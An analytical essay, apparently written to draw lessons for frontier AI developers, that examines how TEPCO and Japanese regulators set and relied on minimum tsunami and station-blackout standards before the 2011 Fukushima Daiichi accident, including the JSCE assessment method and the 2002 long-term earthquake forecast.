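# TEPCO's reliance on minimum safety standards before Fukushima, and what it implies for AI developers

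## The accident and the principle that the operator is responsible for safety

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident began on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply of a six-reactor plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned and operated the plant. Three reactor cores melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Fukushima and Chernobyl are the only accidents rated 7, the highest level on the international scale for nuclear events. TEPCO had assessed its tsunami defences against a standard that Japan's regulator accepted, but in 2008 the company had obtained its own, far higher estimate of how high a tsunami could reach. The case raises the question of what a company owes the public when it meets the rules but has reason to think they are too weak. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable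 general-purpose AI models, face a similar question because they often know more about their systems than any authority does.

Japan's parliament, the National Diet, set up an independent inquiry, which reconstructed the events in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). The earthquake struck at 14:46. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically; Units 4, 5 and 6 were already down for inspection. A reactor still gives off heat after it shuts down and needs cooling, which at Fukushima Daiichi depended heavily on electricity. The shaking damaged transmission equipment and cut the plant off from the grid. A back-up line from a neighbouring utility could not feed Unit 1 because the sockets did not match. Emergency diesel generators started, but the tsunami peaked at about 15:37 and flooded generators, wiring and pumps.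 The water rose to 14 metres above sea level, while the reactor and turbine buildings stood on ground at 10 metres and the seawater pumps at 4. Units 1 to 4 lost all alternating-current power, which engineers call a station blackout. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost their batteries, while Unit 3 kept its batteries until the small hours of 13 March.

According to TEPCO's computer analysis, core damage began at Unit 1 around 18:50 that evening, at Unit 3 on the morning of 13 March and at Unit 2 on the evening of 14 March. Hydrogen exploded in three of the reactor buildings, including Unit 4's, where it had flowed back from Unit 3. Staff worked by flashlight with a severe-accident manual that was missing parts of its diagrams. An estimated 167 workers received more than 100 millisieverts of radiation. Only a fifth of the host town's residents knew of the accident when the order to leave the three-kilometre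 zone came at 21:23. Some evacuees moved several times, sometimes into areas with more radiation. The commission thought the earthquake itself might have damaged safety equipment at Unit 1, whereas TEPCO blamed the tsunami.

### The company and the authorities around it

TEPCO held the licence to run the plant, which made it the operator, or "licensee" in nuclear law. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), inspected plants and judged whether they met the rules, but NISA was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a panel of experts in the Cabinet Office, wrote safety guidelines and gave a second opinion on NISA's reviews.

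Two private bodies were also important. The Federation of Electric Power Companies (FEPC), the utilities' association, negotiated with the regulators on their behalf. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE), a professional society, had no regulatory power, but in 2002 it published the method utilities used to calculate tsunami heights at their plants, and the regulator accepted it.

The parliamentary inquiry (the Diet commission) judged the accident "manmade" and blamed TEPCO, the regulators and the government. To weigh that verdict and the objections to it, readers need to know what the international nuclear community expected of operators before 2011.

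### Design basis, minimum and ceiling

Nobody can build a nuclear plant to survive every conceivable event, so designers decide in advance what it must survive. *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999), a report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes this practice. Designers assume a range of failures, work out what each safety feature must do to control them, and design the feature for the most demanding case. These most demanding cases are called design-basis accidents. Similarly, the design-basis tsunami is the wave height that a plant must be able to withstand. Anything worse is beyond the design basis, and it is called a severe accident if it damages the reactor core.

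For existing plants, the advisory group set a target of less than about one case of severe core damage in 10,000 years of a plant's operation. If a flood high enough to disable the cooling came once in a thousand years and melted the core each time, that hazard alone would cause core damage at ten times the target rate.

Designers protect plants through "defence in depth", arranging several levels of protection so that when one fails the next takes over. The advisory group asked for special attention to fire, flooding and earthquakes, because a single such event can weaken several levels at once. It also wanted designers to avoid "cliff edge effects", where a small deviation causes grossly abnormal behaviour. A tsunami at a coastal plant can do both kinds of harm. The buildings stay dry while the sea remains below the level of the site, but if it rises a few metres higher, the same water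 reaches the generators, the switchgear and the batteries. A modest error in the design-basis tsunami can therefore have very serious consequences.

Operators often work to a regulatory minimum, the least that a regulator requires or accepts. The regulator may have written this figure into law or adopted it from a professional body such as the JSCE. The operator may not do less than the minimum, and may well have to do more. It treats the minimum as a maximum when it stops there even though its own evidence shows a greater hazard.

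Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator accepts a sea wall built against a five-metre wave. An operator that builds the wall and has no reason to expect a higher wave is relying on the best estimate available, though it may still be unlucky. If its engineers then calculate a ten-metre wave and find the calculation sound, but the company changes nothing because the accepted figure is still five, it is treating the minimum as a ceiling. Only the operator's knowledge has changed, which is why so much of the argument about TEPCO concerns what its managers knew, when they knew it and how far they had reason to believe it.

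Radiation protection has long had a similar distinction. The law sets maximum doses for workers and the public. The IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) states that such limits mark a legal bound of acceptability and are "insufficient in themselves to ensure the best achievable protection". Operators must also optimise protection, which means providing the highest level of safety they can reasonably achieve.

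The word "reasonably" leaves room for argument. The IAEA did not want safety measures to limit the use of a plant unduly, and it included economic factors among those to weigh. The advisory group warned against spending resources on improvements with only marginal effects, and expected whoever proposed an improvement to justify it by its urgency, merit and cost. An operator can therefore decide against a higher wall and still follow the principles, but only if it has assessed the risk. It must repeat that assessment over the life of the plant and allow for gaps in knowledge, and compliance with a limit is not a substitute for it.

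### Three Mile Island and the Kemeny Commission

The worry that compliance might replace safety predates Fukushima by three decades. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. President Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny. In its report that October, the commission warned that people can come to equate meeting the regulations with safety, and wrote in its recommendations that "merely meeting the requirements of a government regulation does not guarantee safety".

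The commissioners wanted a new regulatory agency to prescribe strict standards, and they also wanted the industry to set and enforce its own standards of excellence.

Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, trained its control-room staff in line with the regulations of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American regulator. According to *Energy*, Time magazine's account of the findings, Kemeny and colleagues judged those standards "shallow" and "inadequate for responding to the accident". The company could therefore comply with the training rules and still have operators who were unprepared for the accident. Metropolitan Edison is an imperfect example of a law-abiding utility, though, because the regulator also proposed to fine it $155,000, the legal maximum, for alleged violations of other safety rules.

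The remedy was also based on the assumption that an industry acting together would raise standards. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations for that purpose within the year. Japan's utilities also acted together, but the Diet commission found that TEPCO used their federation to oppose new safety regulations and prolong the talks about them.

### How the principle entered the international texts

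After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, the IAEA's advisory group drafted safety principles meant to apply to every country and every type of plant. It published them in 1988 and kept their substance in its 1999 revision. The group wrote that "ultimate responsibility" for a plant's safety rests with the operating organisation and is "in no way diluted" by the separate work of designers, suppliers, contractors, constructors and regulators. On this view, a regulator's approval does not relieve the operator of its duty any more than a supplier's guarantee does.

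The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) put the idea into treaty law. Article 9 requires each state to ensure that "prime responsibility for the safety of a nuclear installation" rests with the company that holds the licence, and to take "appropriate steps to ensure that each such licence holder meets its responsibility". The preamble, however, reaffirms that responsibility for nuclear safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant. The two statements can be reconciled, because a state answers to other states for what happens on its territory and meets part of that duty by holding the operator responsible for the plant. Still, a company inclined to regard safety as the government's job could find some support for that view in the preamble.

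The IAEA's 2006 principles open with the same idea in wider form. Principle 1 assigns "the prime responsibility for safety" to whoever is in charge of a facility or activity that creates radiation risks. The IAEA added that the licensee keeps this responsibility throughout the lifetime of the plant and cannot delegate it. A footnote extends the responsibility to people who run a facility without a licence. This goes further than the Convention, which defines a licence as the authorisation to *have* the responsibility for a plant, because it ties the duty to running something dangerous rather than to holding a permit.

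The most pointed wording is in the IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (GSR Part 1, 2010). Requirement 5 calls on governments to assign prime responsibility for safety "expressly" to whoever is responsible for the facility. Requirement 6 calls on them to state that complying with the regulator's regulations and requirements "does not relieve the person or organization responsible" of that prime responsibility.

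The words "or adopted" matter for Fukushima. Following a method that a regulator has adopted, like following any other requirement, does not reduce the operator's duty. This applies even to a method drawn up by the country's leading civil engineers, though such a method may deserve more trust as evidence than an ordinary government rule. The IAEA printed this edition in September 2010, six months before the accident and too late to guide TEPCO's 2008 decisions, but the 2006 principles had already established that the operator cannot delegate this duty.

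### Why the operator, and what remains for the regulator

The advisory group held the operator responsible for safety mainly because the operator controls the plant. Once an operating organisation accepts possession of a plant, it is "in complete charge" of it and has the authority to match. It retains and trains the staff, writes the procedures and assigns the resources. A regulator can forbid and require things, but it does not operate the plant.

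An operator's control of its plant gives it knowledge that the regulator may lack. Its staff see the equipment every day, and it commissions studies of its own site. The IAEA requires governments to give the regulator legal power to demand all necessary safety information, even when it is proprietary, and to inspect the premises of designers, suppliers and contractors. The regulator needs these powers because it does not already have all this information. For some time after a worrying new estimate arrives, the operator may therefore be the only party able to act on it.

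The operator also earns the plant's revenue and pays for its walls and generators. Article 11 of the Convention requires states to ensure adequate funds for each plant's safety throughout its life, and the IAEA expected the licensee to devote resources to safety in proportion to the risk.

Each of these reasons also has a drawback. A company that must pay for a wall, and may lose income while the plant is shut down, has a motive to conclude that the wall is unnecessary. A company that learns of a hazard before anyone else can withhold the information. Because operators need oversight, the international texts require an independent regulator, but they leave the prime responsibility for safety with the operator.

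The regulator also bears a large share of the responsibility for safety. According to the advisory group, it develops the standards, issues licences, inspects plants, orders corrections and, if necessary, withdraws the licence. It needs its own expertise and protection from undue pressure. Under the IAEA's principles, nobody may start up a plant without first demonstrating to the regulator's satisfaction that the safety measures are adequate, and later reassessments must also satisfy the regulator. The operator therefore has "prime" but not sole responsibility. A regulator that accepts a weak standard fails in its duty, but an operator that uses that standard as an excuse still fails in its own, so evidence against NISA does not by itself clear TEPCO.

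According to the advisory group, a regulator does not try to take primary responsibility for safe operation away from the operator, because doing so could reduce safety. The group did not explain how. Plausibly, engineers who expect the regulator to decide what is dangerous stop looking for dangers themselves, and the regulator, which has fewer people and knows less about the plant, finds fewer of them. If so, relying on the regulator is dangerous even when the regulator is honest and competent.

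### Which of these texts bound Japan

Only the Convention was legally binding on Japan. Japan had helped to write it. The IAEA's record of the 1994 conference lists Japan among the 15 states that sat on the drafting committee with its Indian chairman. Japan signed the Convention on 20 September 1994, the day it opened for signature, and accepted it on 12 May 1995, according to the IAEA's list of Japan's treaty commitments. The Convention entered into force on 24 October 1996, according to the IAEA's notice.

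The Convention was a soft form of law. Its parties called it an "incentive Convention" and committed themselves to principles rather than detailed standards. Each state reports on what it has done, and the others review the report in confidential debates at meetings no more than three years apart. If states disagree about what an article means, they consult. The Convention also bound only Japan and not TEPCO, whose duties came from Japanese law.

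Some of its articles nonetheless apply closely to what happened at Fukushima Daiichi. Article 6 required states to have their existing plants reviewed and, where necessary, to urgently make "all reasonably practicable improvements". If a plant could not reach the required level, they should plan to shut it down, though they could consider the country's energy needs and the economic effects when choosing the date. Article 14 requires them to keep safety assessments up to date in light of "significant new safety information". Article 17 requires procedures for re-evaluating, as necessary, the features of a site that affect safety. A credible new estimate of tsunami height would seem to fall under both Articles 14 and 17. Japan had thus agreed by treaty to keep a site's hazard figures up to date after the plant was licensed.

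Article 8 requires the regulator's functions to be effectively separate from those of any body that promotes nuclear energy. NISA's position inside METI fits poorly with this requirement. A government could argue that a distinct agency within the ministry was enough, since the article concerns the separation of functions, but that argument is weak when the ministry has an interest in keeping reactors running.

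The IAEA's principles and requirements had less force. They bind the agency in its own work and states in operations that it assists. Otherwise states adopt them at their discretion, even where they use the word "shall". The IAEA also conceded that some plants built to earlier standards might not fully meet the current ones, and left each state to decide how to apply the current standards to those plants. That concession covers a plant as old as Fukushima Daiichi, which went through licensing in the 1960s. The advisory group's principles ranked lower still. The IAEA had not asked member states to comment on them, its board had not adopted them, and its director general stated in the foreword that they were not a safety standard. The Kemeny Commission had written for an American president and had no authority in Japan.

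Requirement 6 is the clearest statement that compliance does not discharge the operator's duty, but for Japan it was guidance. The treaty that did bind the country contains the principle without making that consequence explicit. Both left it to the government to put the duty into domestic law, and the Diet commission found that Japanese law had not specified the "unambiguous responsibility that operators should bear for a nuclear disaster". TEPCO could find out which tsunami height its regulator would accept. If the commission read the law correctly, the company had no equally plain rule that its responsibility went beyond meeting that height.

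## How Japan set the minimum, 1966 to 2002

TEPCO chose the first tsunami height that the Japanese government accepted for Fukushima Daiichi. When the company applied for permission to build the plant in July 1966, it had to assume a maximum tsunami height, and there was no official standard for determining one. It used the highest past tsunami it knew of, which had crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. That gave a design-basis tsunami of 3.122 metres above the local reference level, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), the company's examination of its own failings. A chronology in TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* shows that the plant's applications and approvals from 1966 to 1972 used the same figure.

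In 1970, a new guide for reviewing reactor designs required plants to withstand the most severe natural conditions that could be predicted from past records. TEPCO's figure already met this requirement because it also came from past records.

The seawater pumps, which carried the reactors' heat to the sea, stood on ground less than a metre above the design height. The ground under the main buildings was almost seven metres above it. A tsunami slightly higher than the Chilean one could therefore disable the pumps even if the buildings stayed dry.

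### The civil engineers' method

For three decades Japan had no common way of calculating a plant's design-basis tsunami. The Nuclear Safety Commission's 1990 guideline stated only that designers should take tsunamis into account, and utilities ran their own simulations site by site. In 1993 an earthquake off south-west Hokkaido sent a destructive tsunami across the Sea of Japan. Seven ministries and agencies responded with a guide to coastal defence, published in 1998, which told planners to consider the largest tsunami they could suppose as well as the largest on record. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Present State of Approaches for Ensuring Safety against Tsunami* states that the society set up a tsunami subcommittee in 1999 for two reasons, the publication of that guide and the lack of a standard method for nuclear plants.

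The subcommittee published the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* in February 2002, after about two years' work. The method begins with a test of the computer model. Engineers search the literature for the past tsunami that affected the site most and describe the earthquake behind it as a rectangular fault. Nine numbers define the rectangle: two for its position, one each for its depth, length, width and amount of slip, and three for its angles. The engineers use these numbers to calculate how the seabed moved, assume that the sea surface starts out in the same shape, and simulate how the wave travels to the coast.

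They then compare the simulation with the heights people recorded on shore, dividing the recorded height at each place by the calculated one. The geometric mean of these ratios, K, must lie between 0.95 and 1.05, so that the model is about right on average. The geometric standard deviation, κ, must stay below 1.45, which limits the scatter. The society itself pointed out that even when K is exactly 1, there is a 50 per cent chance that the true height at the site was greater than the calculated one.

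Next comes the choice of earthquakes that might happen in future. The engineers divide the sea around Japan into source regions and give each region a "standard fault model", a typical fault for the kind of earthquake that occurs there. They set its size by moment magnitude (Mw), which depends on the seismic moment M₀:

log₁₀ M₀ = 1.5 Mw + 9.1, where M₀ = μ × length × width × slip

Here μ is the stiffness of the rock. Because the scale is logarithmic, an increase of 0.1 in magnitude raises the moment by about 41 per cent. For each region, the method used the magnitude of the largest earthquake on record there.

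Nobody can know exactly where and how the next fault will slip, so the engineers vary the standard model in what the society called a parametric study. Along the Japan Trench, where one plate slides under another off the Pacific coast, they change the fault's position, depth, compass direction, dip and slip angle. They vary the most influential factors first, keep the combination that is worst for the plant, and then vary the remaining factors. Where past earthquakes allow statistics, they can use one standard deviation as the range.

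The engineers take the highest wave at the site from all these runs and add the mean high tide. They do the same for the lowest water level, because the pumps need water to draw on. Finally, they check that the design-basis tsunami exceeds every recorded and calculated past tsunami at the site, and that the highest of the simulated waves exceeds every recorded height along the neighbouring coast. The society reported that its method gave heights that were, on average, twice those of the historical tsunamis.

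The method was serious engineering and a clear advance on designing for a single past tsunami. The Japan Electric Association based its 2008 guidelines on it, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission cited it in 2009, and the IAEA cited it in 2011.

### Why the figure off Fukushima was low

The parametric study varied the fault's position and tilt but not the earthquake's magnitude. The society stated that it dealt with uncertainty about magnitude only indirectly, through the other factors. It reasoned that on coasts with a long history of plate-boundary earthquakes, the largest one in each region "would have already occurred". The method therefore depended on which earthquakes each region's records happened to include.

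Historical records contained little about the sea off Fukushima. The largest known event there was an earthquake in 1938, on the landward side of the trench. Much bigger tsunamis had started near the trench itself, but further north, off the Sanriku coast in 1896, and further south, off the Boso peninsula in 1677. The fault models in the method show how far apart these events were.

| Earthquake | Position relative to Fukushima | Magnitude of the fault model | Fault length and width | Slip |
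|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1896 | North, near the trench | 8.3 | 210 km × 50 km | 9.7 m |
| 1938 | Off Fukushima, landward side | 7.8 | 100 km × 60 km | 2.3 m |
| 1677 | South, near the trench | 8.2 | 200 km × 50 km | 6.5 m |

The 1896 model has about five times the seismic moment of the 1938 one and more than four times the slip. The method assigned no source to the stretch of trench off Fukushima, between the northern and southern sources. According to TEPCO's chronology, there was no model for that stretch because no tsunami had started there before. When the company placed a large earthquake there in 2008, it calculated a tsunami height of 15.7 metres. The simulation technique could produce a high figure off Fukushima, but the list of permitted earthquakes kept the result low.

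The society had made this list narrower than it needed to be. It took its regions from a published map that divided the seas into large tectonic blocks. But it let assessors confine a source to a smaller area, based on where past earthquakes had struck, because earthquakes of a given size and type had not occurred everywhere within a block. The final check could not detect such an omission. On a coast with a short or quiet record, both the assumed earthquake and the historical heights that the result must exceed are small, so a low estimate passes easily.

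The method required the magnitude in each region to be "equal to or greater than" that of the fault model reproducing the largest recorded tsunami, so an operator could enter a bigger earthquake and still comply. But elsewhere the text describes the assumed earthquakes as being on the scale of the historical maximum, and the standard models used that scale.

Better seismologists would probably not have chosen very differently in 2002. After the accident, the Japanese government's inquiry asked several seismologists what they had believed beforehand, and their answers, reported in *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, were largely consistent. Many had accepted a theory that magnitude 9 earthquakes occur only where young, light plates converge, as off Chile and Alaska. Seismologists also generally believed that earthquakes repeat past patterns. Based on a four-century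 record, they expected at most about magnitude 7.5 on the landward side off Fukushima. They disagreed about the trench side, where some thought a magnitude 8 earthquake was possible along its whole length. Kunihiko Shimazaki, who chaired the national committee for earthquake prediction, held that the record was far too short to rule one out.

The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0. By the formula above, its moment was about 45 times that of a magnitude 7.9 earthquake, the largest that the society listed for the region off Fukushima. No group of experts had predicted an earthquake that large, so the failure to foresee it is weak evidence of bad faith among the civil engineers. The gap in the trench is a better target for criticism, because experts were still disputing it and the method was based on the view that led to lower walls. A government earthquake body took the other side five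 months later.

### What TEPCO did with the result

TEPCO applied the new method immediately and calculated a tsunami height of 5.4 to 5.7 metres, more than two metres above the Chilean figure. Water at that height would cover the ground where the seawater pumps stood but stay over four metres below the main buildings. TEPCO says it responded by raising pumps, writing procedures and making buildings watertight.

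In early 2002, TEPCO went beyond the old minimum. When a better estimate showed a greater hazard, the company spent money on the plant. It did not yet have a higher estimate of its own that it was setting aside. But the work closely followed the accepted number. TEPCO worked on the pumps because they were at risk at 5.7 metres. The JSCE method did not cover whether the plant could survive a wave that exceeded the calculation. It covered only water levels, not the force of the wave or the sand it carries.

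### Who wrote the method

The 2002 document names 51 people in the subcommittee and its secretariat, including leading tsunami researchers such as Fumihiko Imamura and Kenji Satake, but does not give their employers. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *委員構成* (2012) lists three people from the 2002 secretariat as industry employees, two at the power industry's research institute and one at TEPCO's design affiliate. They may have changed jobs between 2002 and 2012, although the 2002 method cites a report that one of them apparently co-wrote for the institute in 2001.

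Two months after the accident, the Japanese press was reporting that power companies and their associates made up most of the subcommittee. Kenji Sakata, the society's president, replied on 10 May 2011 in a statement titled *土木学会原子力土木委員会津波評価部会策定の報告書「原子力発電所の津波評価技術」について* (2011). Sakata conceded that many members came from the utilities but gave no number. He wrote that they had joined as specialists in plant safety who could judge from practical experience which figures and precautions a designer needs, not as customers placing orders. He complained that critics had looked only at the subcommittee's membership and not at the report's contents. He argued that the report rested on an exhaustive survey of past tsunamis and set out an objective, systematic procedure, which left no room for members' interests to influence it.

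Sakata's defence holds for the wave equations and the tests of fit, which anyone could repeat. It is much weaker for the choice of earthquakes. Assuming no large earthquake along a stretch of the trench because none had happened there in four centuries was a judgement, and every utility with a plant on that coast had a financial interest in it. But the critics could not show from a membership list that anyone had biased that judgement, and the seismologists' own views in 2002 explain it reasonably well without bias.

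The inquiry of the National Diet of Japan took a harsher view in 2012. It found that the society had decided on the method "through an unclear process, and with the improper involvement of the electric power companies", and that NISA then accepted it as a standard without examining its validity. The finding about NISA matters more, because an industry can hardly be kept out of a technical committee when it employs so many of the people who understand the subject. A regulator can still protect the public if it asks why the committee's draft includes no tsunami source off Fukushima and has the staff to judge the answer.

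The engineers were later more critical of themselves in the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016), a full revision. They wrote that they had to face their failure to estimate the earthquake and tsunami that occurred. In 2002, when the techniques were still developing, they had used the largest recorded tsunami as the benchmark and assumed that others would actively add new knowledge as it emerged. They accepted that underestimating the tsunami was a major cause of the accident, but they thought it was an equal or perhaps greater failing that so little had been done to prepare for a wave beyond the estimate.

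The revised edition also includes a notice that its methods do not indicate "a minimum required level" for an assumed tsunami, and that users are responsible for any harm from using them. In 2002 the society had offered "a standard assessment method" for the safety of Japan's plants. The later notice returns the duty to the operator, where the IAEA's principles had placed it. It also exposes a gap in the earlier arrangement, in which the engineers expected users to keep the method up to date, NISA had adopted it without examining it, and TEPCO could cite both the engineers and NISA.

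The Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *委員/常時参加者構成* (2025) still lists employees of TEPCO and several other power companies as members, alongside a larger number of academics. The society now checks for conflicts of interest. One such review, the society's *幹事会事前審議結果*, reports that 11 companies had commissioned the tsunami research, and that members from these companies, the industry's institute, and consultants and builders who might win related work together made up no more than half of the total.

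### Severe accidents and long blackouts

The authorities at least accepted a figure for tsunamis, but they left both the measures and the standard for accidents beyond the design basis to the companies. In 1991 a Nuclear Safety Commission panel stated that operators should devise and carry out such measures using their own "technical competency" and "expertise", and that the authorities would not regulate the details. The commission adopted a policy on severe accidents in May 1992, and in July the ministry then in charge of nuclear power asked utilities to draw up their plans.

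There were reasonable arguments for leaving accident management to plant operators. It often means improvising with whatever still works, and the people who run a plant know best what that might be. Detailed rules could also lock in crude early measures. TEPCO did carry out a programme between 1994 and 2002, which included adding systems for venting the containment vessels and links that let neighbouring units share their emergency diesel generators.

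The programme then stopped because, according to TEPCO's 2013 self-examination, no new knowledge about severe accidents seemed to have appeared and periodic reviews put the risk of core damage no higher than at reactors abroad. The programme had covered only accidents that start inside the plant, such as a burst pipe or a generator that fails to start. TEPCO's own reactor-safety staff expected earthquakes, floods and other external events to have a greater impact, yet no notable measures followed in the next ten years. In the late 1990s engineers at Fukushima Daiichi drew up plans against internal flooding and fire, but lacked the capacity to carry them out. TEPCO gave low priority to a proposal for power links between Units 1 to 4 and Units 5 and 6 because it thought they would so rarely be needed. An air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept running on the day of the tsunami, but it is uncertain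 whether a link would have helped, because the water destroyed so much of the wiring at the other units.

The Diet commission found a more basic defect in the voluntary equipment, which had a lower yield strength than the regulated safety equipment used in normal operation. Yield strength is the load at which a material starts to deform permanently. Equipment for severe accidents has to work after the ordinary safety systems have failed, so it should be at least as strong as those systems. At Japanese plants, an earthquake strong enough to break the regulated systems would probably break the backup too. The commission judged the country's severe-accident measures practically ineffective.

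TEPCO admits that its utilities' federation strongly opposed making the measures compulsory. The federation feared disproportionately costly demands. It also feared that a utility that accepted a new safety requirement might seem to concede that its plant had been unsafe without it, which would help opponents of nuclear power who were trying to overturn plant licences in court. The companies therefore had reasons to prefer voluntary measures that were unrelated to engineering flexibility. TEPCO wrote this account after critics had dismissed its first accident report as self-justification, so it had some motive to appear contrite. But companies rarely invent such admissions, and the Diet commission, an outside body, had already reached much the same conclusion.

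Station blackout received even less attention. The safety guideline described a long blackout as very unlikely in Japan and did not require operators to design for one. Planning for short blackouts assumed that the batteries would keep working. According to the Diet commission, NISA told the operators that they did not need to consider a blackout because the probability was small and other measures were in place. It then asked them to write a report giving a suitable rationale. The commission obtained this evidence only by using its legal power to demand documents, after NISA had failed to answer several requests.

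The order of events is damning, because the regulator reached its conclusion first and the companies then supplied the argument for it. A regulator may properly ask operators for data on how often their power lines fail and how quickly crews repair them, since nobody else has that data.

In December 1999 a storm flood overtopped the defences of the Le Blayais plant in France, entered three buildings and caused a loss of power. TEPCO looked into why the French walls had failed, confirmed that Japanese designs already assumed the worst conceivable tsunamis and tides, and did nothing more. TEPCO later said it had missed the more general lesson that a flood can easily disable every power source at once, and had remained "trapped" by the guideline's treatment of long blackouts. It also worried about the cost of extra measures, the additional work and the risk of losing the plant's licence if it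 admitted that this could happen.

In March 2001 the Maanshan plant in Taiwan lost its outside power and its emergency diesel generators failed to start. This time the Japanese authorities ordered TEPCO to investigate. The company replied that its inspections and maintenance made a similar accident very unlikely and that staff could deal with one at an early stage. The authorities accepted this assurance without fresh evidence of their own, and the investigation ended. TEPCO had relied on the official view of blackouts, and its reply now helped to confirm that view.

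Because the industry had helped set the minimum, meeting it should have reassured TEPCO less. If an independent body with its own experts had arrived at 5.7 metres, or had concluded that long blackouts could be ignored, its agreement would have been real evidence that TEPCO was right. But industry staff had helped write the tsunami method, and the operators had supplied the rationale on blackouts and chosen the severe-accident measures themselves, so the regulator's acceptance added little to what the companies already believed. Academic experts also shaped the tsunami method, and officials decided what to accept, but TEPCO was well placed to know how much of the minimum rested on the industry's own judgement.

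## TEPCO's own estimate of 15.7 metres, 2002 to 2008

The government approved TEPCO's tsunami height of 5.4 to 5.7 metres in March 2002. In July another government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, which assesses earthquake hazards, published a forecast that cast doubt on that height. It concluded that a large tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench from northern Sanriku to Boso, including the stretch off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. A tsunami earthquake raises a much bigger wave than its shaking would suggest. The forecast, known as the long-term evaluation, gave a magnitude of about 8.2 and a chance of about 20 per cent that one would strike somewhere along the trench within 30 years.

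### Why seismologists disagreed

According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012), some experts thought the trench off Fukushima had been so quiet because the plates there grip each other only weakly, so they slip before they can store enough strain for a large earthquake. Kunihiko Shimazaki, the seismologist who thought the historical record too short to rule one out, considered this theory irrelevant to tsunami earthquakes. As he told the government's inquiry, tsunami earthquakes happen where the grip is weak, so a weak grip off Fukushima was no reason to think the area was safe from them.

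Shimazaki gave up this explanation after 2011, because that earthquake caused a huge tsunami where the plates had gripped each other firmly, and he conceded that the mechanism was unresolved. His forecast held up better. Some researchers now think the 2011 disaster combined two kinds of tsunami, one of them like the 1896 tsunami but further south along the trench. The long-term evaluation had allowed for that kind, although academic seismologists had not expected the two to occur together.

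*Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents* reports that other experts kept to the older view that such earthquakes occur only in particular areas. At the request of the Cabinet Office's disaster management division, the headquarters also added a preface warning that data on past earthquakes were incomplete and that its predictions of likelihood and size contained errors. The warning applied to the whole evaluation, not specifically to the trench off Fukushima. It gave TEPCO good reason to treat the 20 per cent figure as approximate, but the JSCE method in effect treated the chance of such an earthquake off Fukushima as zero.

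The Central Disaster Management Council, which draws up the government's disaster plans, also set the forecast aside. Its expert panel met 17 times between October 2003 and January 2006 to choose the earthquakes that Japan's north-eastern coasts should prepare for. Many members wanted to include places with no recorded earthquake, reasoning that the next one may be due there, but the panel based its final list on past earthquakes. Its secretariat explained that the list created a legal duty to draw up plans, which needed persuasive grounds, and that the long-term evaluation contained no fault model to simulate.

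TEPCO later cited this omission to defend its own caution, but it is a weak defence. A council that obliges local governments along a whole coast to prepare can reasonably start with earthquakes that are known to recur, but a nuclear plant has to withstand much rarer events. TEPCO itself made this distinction when it helped its case, describing the JSCE method as very conservative compared with the council's approach.

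### How rare the forecast earthquake was

A 20 per cent chance of an earthquake within 30 years leaves an 80 per cent chance of none. If p is the chance in any one year, and every year carries the same risk, then

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.80, so p = 1 − 0.80^(1/30) ≈ 0.0074

This is about 0.7 per cent a year, or about once in 135 years. It roughly matches the historical record of three such earthquakes along the trench in 400 years.

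Most of those earthquakes would strike too far from Fukushima Daiichi to cause the worst wave there. A fault as long as the 1896 one takes up about a quarter of the trench, and the evaluation gave any stretch of that length about a 6 per cent chance of such an earthquake in 30 years. The same formula gives 0.2 per cent a year, or about one earthquake every 500 years.

That is frequent for a nuclear hazard, though remote by everyday standards. TEPCO acknowledged in its 2013 self-examination that nuclear designers can generally ignore events only if they happen less than once in a million years. The forecast earthquake was about 2,000 times as frequent as that. If every such earthquake off Fukushima led to core damage, this hazard alone would cause it 20 times as often as the IAEA advisory group's target of once in 10,000 years.

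The estimated risk exceeds the advisory group's target even if the forecast is doubtful. If a manager at TEPCO had thought there was only one chance in ten that the headquarters was right, the rate would have fallen to once in about 5,000 years, still twice the target. To get below the target on these assumptions, the manager would have had to be at least 95 per cent sure that the headquarters was wrong, and expert opinion was nowhere near that one-sided. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the earthquake would flood the plant, which TEPCO had not calculated in 2002.

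Japan had no official figure for an acceptable level of nuclear risk. In December 2003, a committee of the Nuclear Safety Commission proposed a provisional goal of limiting the health risk from nuclear power to about one in a million per year. The committee's chairman, Shunsuke Kondo, told the government's inquiry that the committee had not discussed tsunamis and that the commission stopped pursuing safety goals after that report.

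TEPCO's departments planned for events of very different rarity. The tsunami specialists had about 400 years of records and assumed that the margins in the JSCE method would cover anything rarer. The reactor-safety departments used the one-in-a-million rule but, as TEPCO later admitted, did not press the tsunami specialists to look further back. The tsunami specialists had no training in severe accidents, so they had little chance to learn what an error of a few metres would do to a reactor.

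### The industry's work on probabilities

TEPCO could have tested the forecast in 2002. The JSCE had published a fault model of the 1896 earthquake five months earlier, and moving it south along the trench would have given a first estimate. TEPCO has since conceded that it was "easy to imagine" the design height rising if a large tsunami could start off Fukushima. At the time, however, the company decided that it needed a more advanced method of prediction and left the forecast to the JSCE, which from 2003 was studying how to calculate the probability of tsunamis of different heights.

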